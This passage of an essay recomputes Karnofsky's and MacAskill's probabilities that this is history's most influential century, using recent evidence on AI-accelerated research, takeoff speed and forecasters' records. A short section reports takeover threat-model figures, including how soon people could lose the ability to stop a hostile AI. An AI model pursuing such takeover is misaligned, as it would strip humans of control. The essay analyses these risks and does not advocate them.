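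### Twice the progress at one company

The AI Futures Project changed its dates in response to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Anthropic is a leading AI company. A small METR team spent 11 weeks examining performance data for Anthropic's released and unreleased models, its computing power and its staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) summarises the findings in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI's help with the research.

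Ajeya Cotra, whose report on biological anchors was the main influence on Karnofsky's dates, now works at METR but took no part in the assessment. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she argues that doubling overall progress means speeding up researchers by far more than a factor of two. Her reasoning goes roughly as follows:

- Progress comes from better software and from more computing power. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. (This is what one gets if software normally supplies between half and two-thirds of progress.) Since AI may not account for the whole acceleration, Cotra widens the range to between 2 and 3.
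- Improving software takes both researchers' work and experiments, which need computing power of their own. If the two matter equally and only the work speeds up, progress rises with the square root of researchers' speed. They therefore have to work 4 to 9 times as fast.
- Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months of this, the necessary speed-up may be about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold speed-up. Cotra stresses that a tenfold speed-up means each researcher does everything ten times as fast, which is worth much more than hiring ten times as many people.

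The evidence has serious limits. METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and Lorica notes that it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic may be pulling ahead of its rivals, or part of its speed-up may come from catching up with them. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looks only at public models can still argue that progress jumped once, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model, and otherwise kept the same pace.

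A faster trend need not come from AI improving AI, either. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared how well different curves predicted results not used to fit them, and found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of AI ability. The acceleration seemed to come from reasoning models, a new kind of model, rather than from a feedback loop. METR likewise thought that other factors had probably contributed more than AI assistance to the faster trend in late 2025.

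Dwarkesh Patel, who hosted the discussion between Erdil and Kokotajlo, found the overall case convincing. Earlier in 2026 he would probably have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He cites METR's assessment and the companies' own figures, such as Anthropic's report that its Claude models led more than 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February.

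His other main reason is AI's success in mathematics. Ord had objected that there was very little evidence that AI could ask powerful questions or find new fields of enquiry. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities, and that AI companies need them less than mathematicians do, because mathematicians want new concepts while a company mostly wants to know whether a change improves its models. So a system that persistently tries out ideas from neighbouring fields could achieve a lot in AI research. One weakness of this comparison is that a computer can often check a proof with little computation, whereas finding out whether an idea improves a large model may take a large training run.

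### Karnofsky's chain with new dates

Karnofsky multiplied a two-thirds chance of transformative AI this century by one-half for humans ceasing to be the main force in world events and, for his stronger claim, by another half for their successors being able to create a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation. Suppose that someone who has followed the news now gives transformative AI a 95 per cent chance of arriving by 2100 and leaves the other two figures alone:

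0.95 × ½ = 48 per cent for the most important century for humanity

0.95 × ½ × ½ = 24 per cent for the most important century for all intelligent life in the galaxy

These figures are illustrations, not estimates published by Karnofsky or anyone else. His original dates give 33 and 17 per cent. Even if transformative AI were certain to arrive this century, the figures would be only 50 and 25 per cent.

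Raising the probability that AI arrives in time from two-thirds to 95 per cent takes strong evidence, with a Bayes factor of 9.5, but it multiplies the odds of the galactic claim by less than 1.6. The claim could be false because AI does not arrive in time or because it arrives without the later consequences. On Karnofsky's original figures, the claim had an 83 per cent chance of being false, with 33 percentage points from the first possibility and 50 from the second. With AI at 95 per cent, that chance is 76 per cent, with 5 points from the first and 71 from the second. Further evidence about when AI will arrive can remove only those 5 points.

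Moving the expected arrival of AI from 2060 to 2030 does not by itself change an estimate for the whole century, since both dates fall within it. Earlier arrival can raise the estimate only by moving probability from after 2100 to before it. Some forecasters still put some probability after 2100. Ord's 80 per cent confidence interval for transformative AI extends more than a hundred years ahead. If the remaining 20 per cent is split equally between earlier and later dates, he gives transformative AI less than a 90 per cent chance of arriving by 2100.

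The later figures, for which Karnofsky had the least support, now matter much more than the date. With the probability of AI at 95 per cent, lowering both figures from 50 to 30 per cent would reduce the probability of the galactic claim to 9 per cent, and raising both to 70 per cent would increase it to 47 per cent.

MacAskill's claim also requires that a lock-in happens this century and that people today can affect it. If each of these conditions has a one in four chance, the new dates raise the claim's probability from about 1 to 1.5 per cent. If each has an even chance, the probability rises from about 4 to 6 per cent.

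### The century and the coming decade

In 2021 Karnofsky gave transformative AI a chance of just over 10 per cent by 2036, so most of his probability for the century lay in later decades. The table applies his two conditional figures to several possible updates. The percentages for AI are assumptions, except for his own. Erdil's median of 2040 implies less than 50 per cent by 2036, and a straight line between Alexander's figures for 2034 and 2045 gives roughly 55 per cent. Patel gave a date without a probability, so 90 per cent represents someone who is confident that Patel is right.

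| Illustration | Transformative AI | Most important century for humanity | Most important century for all intelligent life in the galaxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2100, Karnofsky in 2021 | 67 per cent | 33 per cent | 17 per cent |
| By 2100, updated | 95 per cent | 48 per cent | 24 per cent |
| By 2036, Karnofsky in 2021 | 10 per cent | 5 per cent | 2.5 per cent |
| By 2036, close to Erdil | 40 per cent | 20 per cent | 10 per cent |
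| By 2036, close to Alexander | 55 per cent | 28 per cent | 14 per cent |
| By 2036, close to Patel | 90 per cent | 45 per cent | 23 per cent |

Forecasts of earlier and faster AI raise the probability for the coming decade between four and nine times, but raise the probability for the century by less than half. With Karnofsky's dates, AI arriving by 2036 accounts for about 15 per cent of his total probability for the century. If the chance of AI arriving is instead 55 per cent by 2036 and 95 per cent by 2100, arrival by 2036 accounts for nearly 60 per cent of the total.

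The rows for 2036 give the chance that the AI arrives by then and leads to the later consequences, which may not be complete until after 2036. A lock-in, for example, might come twenty years after the AI that made it possible, so these rows don't imply that the 2030s are the most important decade.

For a donor, the change in which decade the AI is expected to arrive matters more than the change in the odds for the century as a whole. Someone who accepted Karnofsky's dates in 2021 could reasonably save for several decades, because the AI was likely to arrive after 2036 if it arrived at all. Under today's forecasts, the same plan has a good chance of spending the money too late.

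Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree greatly about the next three years, but they could put nearly the same figure into Karnofsky's calculation for the century. Even a median of 2040 leaves sixty years for AI to arrive before 2100.

### Current estimates of the takeoff

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about the software-only singularity, an intelligence explosion in which AI systems improve rapidly by continually finding more efficient ways to use a fixed stock of computing power and data. Erdil describes a case where this produces ten years of progress in six months. He gives something like it a 10 to 20 per cent chance in the next three years, and Kokotajlo gives it more than 50 per cent. Patel reports that they agreed this was not a huge difference, since the world needs a plan on either view. Moving from 20 to 50 per cent requires evidence with a Bayes factor of 4, and moving from 10 to 50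 per cent requires a factor of 9.

In 2019, Paul Christiano put the chance of another growth revolution within a century at more than 10 per cent. He now expects very rapid progress very soon. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants developers to pause.

Alexander's estimates in Astral Codex Ten, made before METR's assessment, are more detailed. He starts from the arrival of AI that could do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs and estimates how long each of several further changes would take.

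| Further change | 25 per cent chance within | 50 per cent chance within | 75 per cent chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90 per cent of fields | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |
| AI actually does half of knowledge-work jobs | 3 years | 10 years | no figure |
| AI could produce a century's worth of technology in a year | 2 years | 10 years | 50 years |
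| People could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate humanity | 3 years | 10 years | 50 years |

A common reason for doubt is that research needs computing power as well as ideas. Alexander calls the speed of self-improvement one of the biggest gaps in his understanding. He thinks self-improvement could stall completely for lack of computing power or become extremely fast, and he expects the world's supply of computing power to become a constraint around 2028. METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

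Experiments could matter a great deal. In Cotra's simple model, researchers would have to work roughly 900 to 1,500 times as fast as they did without AI to reach Erdil's twentyfold pace with the same growth in computing power, and faster still if ideas become harder to find. They are now perhaps 10 times as fast. That doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion, because AI systems may become far better at choosing which experiments to run, which would make experiments matter less than the model assumes. But METR measured one doubling of the pace, and a twentyfold increase requires more than four doublings.

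Cotra also makes a case for expecting more. She thinks that naively extrapolating a compounding speed-up gives superintelligence within a year. This assumes that each round of improvement will be enough to produce the next, which Erdil doubts.

Slow adoption is a separate reason for doubt, about AI's effects more than its abilities. Personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable in most jobs to being present in most of them. Alexander thinks AI will spread faster because it can do much of its own installation and staff training, but he expects regulation to cause long delays in some fields. One of Patel's readers wrote that he used AI at work every day and saw nothing like the progress Patel described. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) agrees that today's models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities.

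This objection is weaker against a takeoff inside AI companies, which don't have to wait for anyone else to adopt their systems. Alexander's median forecasts reflect this, with AI surpassing the top human geniuses in most fields about six years before it does half of knowledge-work jobs.

People might also choose to slow down. The AI Futures Project's date of 2027 is conditional on their not doing so. Alexander gives only a 15 per cent chance that talks between the United States and China would produce a well-designed pause, even if the American government wanted one.

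### What a fast takeoff does to the later steps

The date AI arrives has almost no effect on the two conditional probabilities in Karnofsky's chain, but the speed of takeoff affects them in three main ways.

When more changes each year, people have less chance of adapting their institutions in time to stay in charge. If a government takes 18 months to agree on a rule for AI, then at METR's estimated pace AI makes as much progress in that time as it used to make in three years. At the pace Erdil describes, it makes as much as it used to make in 30 years. A rule written for the systems that existed when the talks began might be useless by the time it is agreed.

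A fast takeoff could also leave fewer groups able to affect the outcome, since a lead of a few months would equal years of ordinary progress. AI development may become concentrated in a few groups even without a fast takeoff. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028* (Patel, 2026), Dwarkesh Patel and his guest Dylan Patel discuss why those two companies are on track to control most of the world's usable computing power. The companies earn more from each unit of computing power than others do and can outbid them for it, and training large models brings economies of scale. If one group gets far enough ahead, no rival can undo what it does, which makes a stable civilisation with a single set of values more likely.

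Less time also makes mistakes more likely to become permanent. Alexander thinks disaster is 20 percentage points less likely with a very good safety team that has years to work than with a mediocre one rushed by its company. He thinks there is a 50% chance that a frightening accident will warn people before they lose the ability to stop a hostile AI. A faster takeoff leaves less time for such a warning and for a response.

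His figures also provide a rough check on Karnofsky's. Multiplying his chance of AI by 2045 by his chance that humans lose the ability to stop it within 50 years gives at least 0.75 × 0.75, or 56 per cent, by 2095, assuming that the length of the gap doesn't depend on when the AI arrives. The same method gives at least 19 per cent by 2037. The 56 per cent is somewhat above the updated 48 per cent for the weaker of Karnofsky's claims, but it covers a still weaker condition, because people who couldn't stop a hostile AI might still run the world if their own AI systems didn't oppose this.

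Alexander gives a 20 per cent chance that the first AI systems with that much power will want to eliminate humanity. If they don't eliminate it, he gives a 30 per cent chance that they or the people who control them will permanently curtail its potential in some other way. Together these give about a 44 per cent chance of a permanent bad outcome. This is close to the one-half chance Karnofsky gives for a lasting civilisation, but his figure includes good futures and applies only if the successors can settle the galaxy.

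Takeoff speed affects the result less than one might expect. Suppose Karnofsky's two conditional figures together come to 40 per cent if the takeoff is fast and 20 per cent if it is slow. If the chance of a fast takeoff, whenever it comes, is Erdil's 20 per cent, the combined figure is 24 per cent. With Kokotajlo's 50 per cent, it is 30 per cent. Given a 95 per cent chance of AI this century, the galactic claim then gets about 23 or 29 per cent. One of the largest current disagreements about AI therefore moves the estimate for the century by about 6 percentage points. The difference would be larger if a fast takeoff were much more than twice as likely as a slow one to have lasting effects.

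A fast takeoff might not raise the probability of MacAskill's claim, and could even lower it. It makes lock-in more likely, but it also gives people less time to understand what is happening and excludes most of them from the decisions. If it doubled the chance of a lock-in this century and halved the chance that an altruist could affect the outcome, the probability that this is the most influential century would stay the same.

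### MacAskill's calculation with the same news

Getting from MacAskill's 2019 prior of 1 in 100,000 to 10 per cent takes a Bayes factor of about 11,000. News about AI can supply a factor that large, but only with help. Suppose there are 100,000 centuries and transformative AI arrives for the first time in exactly one of them. Call the probability that this one is also the most influential q. Before seeing any evidence, a person has no idea which century AI arrives in. Once they learn that it arrives in their own, the probability that they live in the most influential century is simply q. The Bayes factor of the discovery is

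99,999 × q/(1 − q)

| Chance that the century in which AI arrives is the most influential (q) | Bayes factor of learning that AI arrives this century | Posterior from a prior of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.1 per cent | 100 | 0.1 per cent |
| 1 per cent | about 1,000 | 1 per cent |
| 10 per cent | about 11,000 | 10 per cent |
| 25 per cent | about 33,000 | 25 per cent |

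In the top row, AI is no more likely to arrive in the most influential century than in any other, so its arrival this century, however certain, is no evidence that this century is the most influential. To reach a probability of 10 per cent, a person must already think there is a 10 per cent chance that the century in which AI arrives is the most influential. The usual reasons for thinking so are the arguments for value lock-in and the time of perils. Evidence that AI is near cannot replace those arguments, but it can show which century they apply to, and that overcomes the tiny prior.

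The calculation also assumes that people can tell when AI is arriving. MacAskill guessed that one century in a hundred would show false signs of being the most influential, which limits the factor to 100. A factor of 11,000 requires that at most about nine of the other 99,999 centuries show signs as convincing as ours. Measurements of AI progress are better evidence than a Qin philosopher's feeling that he lived at a unique moment, so they should produce fewer false alarms. But a civilisation that lasts for millions of years might go through many technological upheavals and have good measurements of each.

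Much of the evidence about AI was available when MacAskill wrote, so the effect of later news is limited by how likely AI this century already seemed. In 2019 he put the chance of a growth revolution within a century at about 10 per cent. If his whole estimate of 0.1 to 1 per cent depended on such a revolution, raising its chance to 95 per cent would multiply the estimate by 9.5, to about 1 to 9.5 per cent. The same increase to 95 per cent would multiply the estimate of someone who already accepted Karnofsky's two-thirds by only 1.4.

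METR's finding is only weak evidence about q. Anthropic's research would probably have sped up by about as much whether AI was going to lock in the world's values permanently or merely make the next few decades very strange. Stronger evidence would have to come from elsewhere, such as whether AI systems can keep the same goals through many generations of successors, or whether one company or country could gain a lead that others could never close. Someone who now puts q at 1 per cent, and is sure that AI will arrive this century, would need evidence with a Bayes factor of 11 to reach 10 per cent.

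## How far such probabilities can be trusted

People will eventually be able to check some parts of these estimates. In 2060, for example, they can check a forecast that AI will automate most scientific research by then. People in 2100 will probably know whether humans still run the world. But they will not know whether their civilisation will last for billions of years, or whether some later century will offer better opportunities to shape it. Forecasters can therefore build up a track record on the first step of Karnofsky's chain, but not on its final claim.

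### A claim without a track record

Checking someone's probabilities takes many forecasts. About 15 per cent of the events to which they give a 15 per cent chance should happen. Large groups of forecasters do well on this test. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms, with forecasts made from hours to years ahead. Events happened about as often as the forecasters expected, but the forecasts had systematic errors in some highly consequential areas.

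The hinge of history hypothesis is a single case that can't be settled until history ends. Even if we knew the answer, we might learn little from it about who had reasoned well. If the hypothesis is false, that outcome is only 1.2 times as likely on MacAskill's estimate of 0.1 per cent as on Karnofsky's 15 per cent (0.999/0.85). It would take 19 separate cases, all turning out false, to favour the lower figure by 20 to 1.

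No one can observe influence directly either, because it depends on what would have happened if people had acted differently. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) describes how the Forecasting Research Institute is tackling a similar problem. To test how well AI systems forecast causes and effects, its researchers use the strategy game *Freeciv*, where they can load a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes. Nobody can do this with history, so hindsight has not settled whether an altruist could have done more in 1960 than in 2019, even though MacAskill and Shulman both know what happened in those years.

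MacAskill's definition of influentialness adds a further difficulty. It measures expected good by our own probabilities, even when we compare ourselves with future people who will know much more. Someone in 2500 who ranks the centuries will use the probabilities of that time, so their ranking could differ from ours without either of us having made a mistake.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute tested forecasts about these risks in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part in four stages of forecasting and discussion over four months. The organisers rewarded accuracy and written reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

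The participants answered 172 questions, 38 of which had known outcomes by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results. Both groups had expected much slower progress in AI than occurred. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3 per cent | 21.4 per cent |
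| AI's score on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions | 7.2 per cent | 25 per cent |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1 per cent | 43.5 per cent |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3 per cent | 8.6 per cent |
| Average | 9.7 per cent | 24.6 per cent |

The four rows all depend on progress in the same kind of AI system, so they are best treated as a single test. On that basis, the outcomes were between 2 and 4 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. Multiplying the rows would give a factor of about 65, but that would be valid only if they were independent.

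The forecasts on climate technology weaken even that. Experts expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about both AI and climate technology, and their forecasts were more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. They may have understood AI better, or experts may tend to be optimistic about their own field, and AI was the field where optimism proved correct.

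Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The median forecast was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat the rule that extended the trend.

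### Newer forecasts of AI progress

People have sometimes underestimated AI, but not always. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looks back six years to a survey in which 352 AI scientists predicted the dates of 32 milestones, and judges their forecasts "just right". But forecasters had already done badly at predicting test scores. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the real first-year scores on MATH and MMLU lay in the far tail of their distributions.

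The institute now runs LEAP, the panel whose forecast for three-hour coding tasks came true early. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to one of these problems on 8 September 2026, which is consistent with that forecast. Alexander reports a forecast that is harder to excuse. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve such a problem that year.

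Todd had done little better, giving a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027. He had also predicted that AI would solve 32 per cent of the problems in FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. That was more optimistic than most LEAP forecasts, but AI had reached 94 per cent by September. Todd finds that AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as developments they expected within six months tended to take between six and eighteen months.

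*AI 2027* also predicted progress that was a little too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that AI was progressing at about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario, and they later raised this to about 75 per cent. That is a good result for a forecast that many people considered extreme.

Most of these successes and failures concern tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's measurements with data that OpenAI and Google released about AI's use in their own research. The forecast length of tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time was 33 times what OpenAI found and 41 times what Google found. For the original *AI 2027* scenario, the ratios were over 100. Forecasters also expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic output by now, and Todd notes that they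 were right. So forecasters who expected rapid progress have a good record on what AI can do in tests, but much less of a record on its effect on the world, which is what Karnofsky used to define transformative AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports longer-term forecasts from LEAP. The median expert gives an 80 per cent chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, and superforecasters give the same figure. If the first step in Karnofsky's chain is set at 80 per cent, the result is a 20 per cent chance that this is the most important century for all intelligent life in the galaxy.

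The panel also rated the likely impact of AI by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. On average, experts gave a 35 per cent chance that AI would matter about as much as electricity, 24 per cent that it would matter as much as agriculture and 11 per cent that it would matter as much as the rise of humans. Someone who expects AI to matter as much as the rise of humans is close to Karnofsky's view, though they may still think a later century will matter more.

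Questions that depend on opinions are easy to misread. In LEAP's first results, experts estimated that 23 per cent of the panel would choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI progress at the end of 2030. The original wording made this look like a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress by then. But someone certain that progress will be moderate might still expect 23 per cent of the panel to call it rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording after readers pointed out the problem in comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. A panel could also vote on which century was the most influential, but the vote would only measure opinion.

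### From a few years to a century

If accurate forecasters agreed about the distant future, their record might give us some reason to trust them about it. The tournament was partly an attempt to find out whether they do agree. After four months of discussion, the median expert still put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their views on long-term risks and found that every correlation was close to zero.

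Skill may still help with long-range questions, since thirty-eight questions over three years are a noisy measure of anyone's ability. But we can't yet use short-run accuracy to judge whether 1 or 6 per cent is nearer the truth, or to judge between estimates for the hinge of history hypothesis. The same problem affects MacAskill's informal comparison of forecasters, which partly persuaded him to take the inside view more seriously.

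*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues, scored predictions made in 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists were better than other forecasters at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting which borders would change. These questions were about slow changes across many countries, so the results are a poor guide to how well people can forecast a single unprecedented transition.

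Accuracy on one subject may also not carry over to another. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*. Kokotajlo correctly predicted chatbots, AI systems that write out their reasoning, and the approximate size of the largest training run in 2024. He was mostly wrong about politics and culture, where he expected AI propaganda to surge and the internet to split into separate ideological worlds. Similarly, the technical forecasts in *AI 2027* are roughly on track so far, but China has not merged its AI companies as predicted.

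The later steps of Karnofsky's chain are mainly political. Whether humans remain in charge, and whether anyone locks in a set of values, will depend on governments, companies and public opinion as well as on what AI can do. Even the most successful AI forecasters have done badly on these subjects.

### The same evidence from different priors

People who agree on the strength of the evidence will still reach different conclusions if they start from different priors. The table applies three Bayes factors to the published starting probabilities for a century or a shorter period. Those probabilities are for somewhat different claims, so the results illustrate the arithmetic and are not new estimates.

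| Starting probability | Proposed by | Posterior with a factor of 3 | With a factor of 100 | With a factor of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | MacAskill, for a million centuries | 0.0003 per cent | 0.01 per cent | 1 per cent |
| 1 in 100,000 | MacAskill, for the first tenth of them | 0.003 per cent | 0.1 per cent | 9 per cent |
| 1 in 1,000 | Karnofsky | 0.3 per cent | 9 per cent | 91 per cent |
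| 1 in 50 | The EA Forum commentary on MacAskill's chapter | 6 per cent | 67 per cent | 99.5 per cent |
| 2.5 per cent | Ord, with the Jeffreys prior | 7 per cent | 72 per cent | 99.6 per cent |
| 5 per cent | Ord, with Laplace's rule | 14 per cent | 84 per cent | 99.8 per cent |

With a factor of 100, which MacAskill describes as decisive, the posterior ranges from 0.01 to 84 per cent depending on the prior, a more than 8,000-fold difference. MacAskill's uncertainty about false signs of being at the hinge could lower the factor from 100 to 10, but that would change the posterior at most tenfold.

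Averaging doesn't solve this, because the result depends on how the averaging is done. Suppose someone gives equal weight to priors of 1 in 100,000 and 5 per cent, and the evidence multiplies the odds by 100. Averaging the priors and then updating gives 72 per cent. Updating each prior separately and averaging the results gives 42 per cent. Taking the geometric mean of the odds, another common way of combining probabilities, gives 7 per cent. Only the first method treats the weights as probabilities and applies Bayes' rule throughout, but someone who gets 72 per cent this way may well decide that the weights were wrong.

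The spread shrinks if people agree on the claim and take the obvious facts about the present into account. MacAskill's outside-view range and Karnofsky's starting point meet at about 1 in 1,000. From there, further evidence that multiplies the odds by 10 raises the probability to 1 per cent, and evidence that multiplies them by 200 raises it to 17 per cent. That range is still wide, but arguments about AI and lock-in could narrow it. People have to be careful not to count the same evidence twice, though. Someone who has already used fast economic growth to get from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 can't use it again to get from 1 in 1,000 to 10 per cent.

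### Sources of bias

MacAskill called the hypothesis "fishy" because poor reasoning could so easily lead people to believe it. One cause he names is the salience of present events. We take past events for granted, and they happened in unfamiliar societies, while future technologies and institutions are unknown.

His example is the Qin philosopher Li Si's "one moment in 10,000 ages". Li Si warned that if his ruler delayed attacking, the feudal lords would recover and form an unbeatable alliance. This is also an example of motivated reasoning, since an adviser who wants immediate action has a reason to call the moment unique. It is less clearly a mistake, because Qin did conquer its rivals, and its ruler founded the first Chinese empire in 221 BC. Li Si was right that the opportunity was unusual, but he had no way to compare it with those of the next 10,000 ages.

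People who think this century is the most important may likewise be right that something momentous is happening but have no good grounds for ranking it above everything to come.

Motivated reasoning is also a danger today, and MacAskill admitted that it could affect people like himself who want more action against extinction. Karnofsky led an organisation that was already spending money on AI risk, and its staff wrote most of the reports he relied on. This is a good reason to check their work, as he did by asking outside experts to review it, but it doesn't show that the work is wrong. Others have a motive to play down the danger from AI, such as companies that develop it and want to avoid regulation.

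A less obvious problem is that the estimates come from a small group of people who have influenced one another. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill thanks Ord, Shulman, Karnofsky and several others for their influence. Few outsiders had criticised the arguments in detail when the paper appeared, though Thorstad, Vinding, Narayanan and Kapoor have since.

Agreement within such a group is weak evidence. Taking the median removes individual mistakes but not shared ones. If the errors in five people's estimates have a correlation of 0.8, averaging the estimates is no better than averaging 1.2 independent ones. Even a large and varied group can share an error, as when both the superforecasters and the experts in the tournament underestimated AI.

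### The comparison with millenarian movements

Groups in many centuries and several religions have believed that history was about to reach its climax, and their central predictions have always failed. In the 1840s, for example, tens of thousands of Americans followed William Miller, a Baptist preacher who had calculated from the Book of Daniel that Christ was about to return. They eventually settled on 22 October 1844 as the date. A sceptic can say that belief in an imminent intelligence explosion has the same features as these movements: a transformation coming soon, either disaster or paradise afterwards, and a small group who foresee it and have a special part to play.

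In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) complains that AI researchers treat superintelligence as both a Holy Grail and a "cool doomsday scenario". He also describes the campaign to halt AI research as intensely moralising and compares its organisation to that of climate activism. But a movement's tone is poor evidence about its claims. The same essay notes that OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, and that result doesn't depend on how the campaigners behave.

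The usual reply to the comparison is that a reference class can supply a starting probability but can't settle a claim when there is specific evidence for it. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard realised that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible, and he soon saw that it could be used to make bombs. Atomic bombs were built within twelve years, so it would have been a mistake to class him with the prophets of doom. The choice of class is also disputable. Transformative AI can be classed both with failed prophecies of a new age and with farming and industry, which did transform the world.

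The record of failed predictions is also partly a selection effect. If a prediction that everyone would die had come true, nobody would be alive to read about it, so the record would contain only failures even if the danger had often been real. This doesn't explain failed predictions of a transformation that people would survive, which most millenarian movements made.

People can check the case for AI along the way, whereas Miller's calculation could not be tested before the date itself. Those who expected larger AI models to become far more capable have made testable predictions for years, and these have mostly come true or proved too cautious. The comparison with millenarian movements has therefore lost most of its force as an objection to forecasts of powerful AI.

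It remains a stronger objection to the claim that the outcome will be permanent. Nobody has tested an intermediate prediction about lock-in lasting for millions of years, and this claim is also the part of the hypothesis that most resembles a prophecy. The argument for permanence relies on general reasoning about what AI could do for its owners. That reasoning is far better than Miller's, but it has been checked against outcomes no more than his was.

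### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue against basing policy on such numbers at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways to estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction. Insurers can count past accidents, but there are no past cases of extinction caused by AI or of anything similar enough. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact from a model of how asteroids move, but there is no such model for AI. That leaves personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that turning it into a number only makes it look more rigorous than it is.

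They add that forecasting records can't show who is good at judging very small risks. A person could exaggerate every small risk and still have an excellent score. Under a common scoring rule, the penalty is the square of the error. If the true chance of an event is 0.01 per cent, someone who says 1 per cent loses only about 0.0001 points per forecast, even though the forecast is a hundred times too high. Someone who says 60 per cent when the true chance is 50 per cent loses a hundred times as much.

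Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should choose policies that work across a wide range of estimates, and should not restrict AI development on the basis of a high estimate of extinction risk. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) repeats the argument. It objects to multiplying uncertain probabilities by enormous stakes, and recommends policies that make society more resilient however AI turns out.

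These doubts apply even more strongly to the hinge of history hypothesis, because extinction would at least be observable, whereas nobody could observe that one century had more influence than all the others. The tournament results also support these doubts, because accurate forecasters showed no sign of sharing a view of long-term risk.

However, if no one can justify an estimate of 15 per cent, no one can justify 0.1 per cent either, so a sceptic can't use a superforecaster's 1 per cent as a reason to relax. The main reason to prefer superforecasters' judgement is their general record, and their underestimates of AI weaken that reason.

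Another reply is that people have to act anyway. A donor who saves everything for a century is behaving as if the next few decades were not especially important. Refusing to state a probability hides this judgement from criticism. Because MacAskill and Karnofsky published their arithmetic, others could find the mistake in the 2019 prior and see how much the 2021 estimate depended on two figures of 50 per cent.

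Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that choosing policies that do well across many possibilities doesn't require any particular probability. This is a good answer when such a policy exists, but it helps less when one option does well only if the hypothesis is true and the other only if it is false.

### Ranges instead of single figures

Some philosophers represent this kind of uncertainty with imprecise credences. A person has a set of probabilities rather than a single one, such as every value between 0.1 and 15 per cent, and doesn't treat any of them as the best guess. If the same option is best under every probability in the set, the person should choose it. If the best option depends on which probability is used, theories differ about what to do, but many allow any option that is best under at least one.

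For example, suppose that spending a grant now is worth 100 if the hypothesis is true and 1 if it is false. Spending now is then worth

1 + 99p

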